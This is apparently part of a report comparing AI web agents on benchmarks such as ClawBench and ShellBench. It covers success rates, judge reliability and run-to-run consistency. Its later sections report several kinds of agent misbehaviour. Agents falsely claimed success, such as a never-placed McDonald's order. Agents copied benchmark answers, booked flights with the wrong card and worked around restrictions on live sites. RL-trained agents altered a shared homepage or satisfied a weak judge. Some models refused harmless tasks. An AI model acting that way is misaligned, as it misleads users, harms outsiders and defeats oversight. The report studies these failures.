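| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.0% | $1.55 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% | $1.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.8% | $3.34 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | $1.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.3% | $0.11 |

With 153 tasks, a success rate of 33.3% has a standard error of 3.8 points, so Claude's lead of 11 tasks over Qwen could be due to chance. Chance does not explain the low success rates, since all eight models failed the same 68 tasks.

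GPT-5.4 scored only 6.5% here, although it scored 86.7% or more on Online-Mind2Web. It averaged only 13 tool calls per task, and in 85 runs it ended the session itself. All eight models used OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold, and Zhang and colleagues point out that another scaffold might give different results. Lu and colleagues had also seen models stop too early in Webwright, and had added a check that sends the agent back to work. The 6.5% therefore reflects how GPT-5.4 behaves in this scaffold more than what it can do on a website.

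Zhang and colleagues report that the judge's verdicts matched people's on 93.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs and 85.0% of GPT-5.4's. For GPT-5.4, the judge passed 10 runs, people passed 13, and the two disagreed on 23. Unless one of these figures is wrong, the judge and people never passed the same run. A judge that failed every run would have matched people on 140 of the 153, ten more than this one did, so the 85% agreement is no evidence that the judge can recognize a successful GPT-5.4 run. Both sets of verdicts still put GPT-5.4's success rate below 9%.

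Agents can score 97% on one live test, Online-Mind2Web, and 33% on another, ClawBench, partly because the tasks, models and scaffolds differ. An Online-Mind2Web task might involve finding the reviews of a recipe with beef sirloin. A ClawBench task can require the agent to copy details from a user's documents into a long form, and one wrong field makes the whole attempt a failure. The leaders on Online-Mind2Web are commercial agents, some of them tuned to that benchmark, and they have no published ClawBench scores.

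Websites' defences against bots also affect reported success rates. Xue and colleagues left out sites protected by CAPTCHAs. Zhang and colleagues removed only tasks with the strictest identity checks, such as a code sent by phone, and many of their agents got stuck on anti-bot pages. Müller credits part of Browser Use's result to a browser that is hard for websites to detect, an advantage a developer can buy without improving the model or the prompt.

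NAIL Group's *ClawBench*, the project's code page, still listed 33.3% as the record, and 机器之心's *33%！Claude、GPT、Gemini 在真实网站上集体翻车，ClawBench 把 AI agent 打回原形* (2026) repeated the figure on September 2. But the models behind it date from early 2026 or before, so it can't be used to predict what GPT-6 or Claude Opus 5.5 would score.

The closest test of newer models is ShellBench, which the OpenClaw Foundation released on November 24, 2026. It sets everyday tasks in simulated workspaces full of emails, calendars, receipts and outdated files, so it doesn't measure browsing on live sites. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that agents with the leading models fail about four tasks in ten. *日常生活成AI最大考驗？* (張, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 62.5%. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 61.4% and cost 17 cents a run, compared with $1.01 for Astra. Changing only the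 scaffold changed a model's score by almost 10 points at most, about the same as its effect on GPT-5's Online-Mind2Web score a year earlier.

### Consistency over repeated runs

A success rate of 60% can describe very different agents. One might always complete the same 60% of tasks and fail the rest, while another might have a 60% chance on every task. If each attempts every task four times, the first succeeds all four times on 60% of tasks and the second on about 13% (0.6⁴). The first is much more useful, because its users can learn which tasks to give it.

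In general, if task i has success probability pᵢ, then

- the ordinary success rate is the average of pᵢ
- the chance of succeeding k times out of k is the average of pᵢᵏ
- the chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ.

Developers often report the probability that an agent succeeds at least once in several attempts, which rises with every extra attempt. A user who wants to leave an agent unsupervised needs to know the probability that it succeeds every time, which falls as the number of attempts grows.

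MolmoWeb-8B, the agent that Gupta and colleagues trained by imitation, completed 35.3% of Online-Mind2Web tasks in one attempt and 60.5% at least once in four attempts. If every task were equally difficult, it would have completed 82% at least once in four, so some tasks must be far easier for it than others. A rough estimate of its consistency assumes that its chance of success varies across tasks according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. Under that assumption, it would succeed in all four attempts on only about 13% of the tasks, fail all four on about 40%, and have mixed results on the remaining 47%.

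Published results rarely include repeated runs, mainly because of the cost. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports an average cost of over $450 per run on Online-Mind2Web, though the double counting inflates this, and it used single runs for most agents. Webwright cost $2.37 per task with GPT-5.4 and $6.09 with Claude Opus 4.7, or about $710 and $1,830 for all 300 tasks. Ten runs with Claude would cost around $18,000. Careerflow charges $10 for each attempt after the first 300, and human grading of all ten runs would add $30,500.

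Müller reports that Browser Use told Claude Code to avoid small changes to the agent, because normal variation between runs hides their effect. A published improvement of two or three points from a single run may also be normal variation.

Researchers have begun to pay more attention to reliability. The Princeton team has stopped adding models to its leaderboard so it can work on measuring reliability. Radar Digital's *ShellBench* (2026) tested 12 models in five scaffolds on 90 scored tasks, with about ten runs of each combination (53,100 in total), and reports that these runs revealed consistency problems.

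### False reports of success

When an agent fails but reports success, the user has no reason to check the result, so the harm can be much greater than the time lost when an agent reports its failure.

机器之心 describes a ClawBench run in which GPT-5.4 had to order a Big Mac and 20 Chicken McNuggets. It found the restaurant, put food in the basket and reported that both items were correct, but never placed the order. Lu and colleagues found that models in Webwright often reported that they had finished when they hadn't. Their scaffold now makes the agent run its finished program from the beginning, save screenshots and judge the result before it can stop. The agent still judges its own work, with the leniency that Andrade and colleagues found in model judges, but it has to produce evidence first.

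Six of the eight models in ClawBench had the opposite fault: they often reached the last confirmation page and then didn't press the button. Some also refused harmless tasks for safety reasons. ClawBench counts both as failures, which makes sense if the user has asked for an order. But an agent that stops to check before spending money may be doing what its developer intended. Training an agent to raise its ClawBench score would remove that caution along with the mistakes.

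Submitting the final request more often doesn't solve the problem either. TIGER-Lab's *ClawBench* leaderboard reports the two parts of the score separately for a second set of 130 tasks. The top agent sent the right kind of final request in 63 tasks, but only 24 of those requests had the right contents. On a working site without the block, the agent would have submitted 39 wrong orders, bookings or forms.

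### Unintended actions

Success rates count an agent that declines a task and one that leaks the user's credit card number while attempting it as the same failure. The Princeton team found in its logs that some agents had booked flights with the wrong card, and others had raised their scores by copying the benchmark's answers from the web. ShellBench counts safety failures separately, and 15.7% of its runs broke at least one safety requirement. In one group of tasks, agents recommended a duplicate or incorrect invoice payment 40.3% of the time.

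In 2021, Nakano and colleagues warned of a version of this danger, in which a model able to fill in web forms could edit Wikipedia to create a convincing source for its own answer. Human demonstrators would not have shown it how, but if the model did this by chance during reinforcement learning, the higher reward would make it more likely to do it again. They considered the risk very low for WebGPT, which could only send search queries and follow existing links.

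Current agents can fill in forms. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites. In most of them, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. These cases confirm that agents can affect outsiders' websites in ways nobody asked for. Confirming the cause that Nakano and colleagues proposed would also require evidence that training had rewarded such behaviour.

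The clearest support for that cause comes from two smaller experiments in which reinforcement learning rewarded the wrong behaviour. Vattikonda and colleagues trained an agent that learned to change a shared homepage because this helped it order hardware. The OpenWebRL team trained one that learned to satisfy a weak judge without doing its tasks.

Prompted agents misbehave too, including those that booked flights with the wrong card. Their developers hadn't fine-tuned them for the task, but the companies that made the models had trained them extensively, so training may still be the cause. In ClawBench, eight models with the same scaffold failed in different ways. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite went idle in 131 of 153 runs, GLM-5 ran out of time in 69, and GPT-5.4 ended 85 runs itself. These behaviors must come largely from the models, and so from their training, although Webwright's check shows that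 a scaffold can limit at least one of them.

None of these studies counts unintended actions or false reports by the same model on the same websites before and after fine-tuning, so the evidence can't show whether fine-tuning produces a safer or more dangerous agent than prompting.
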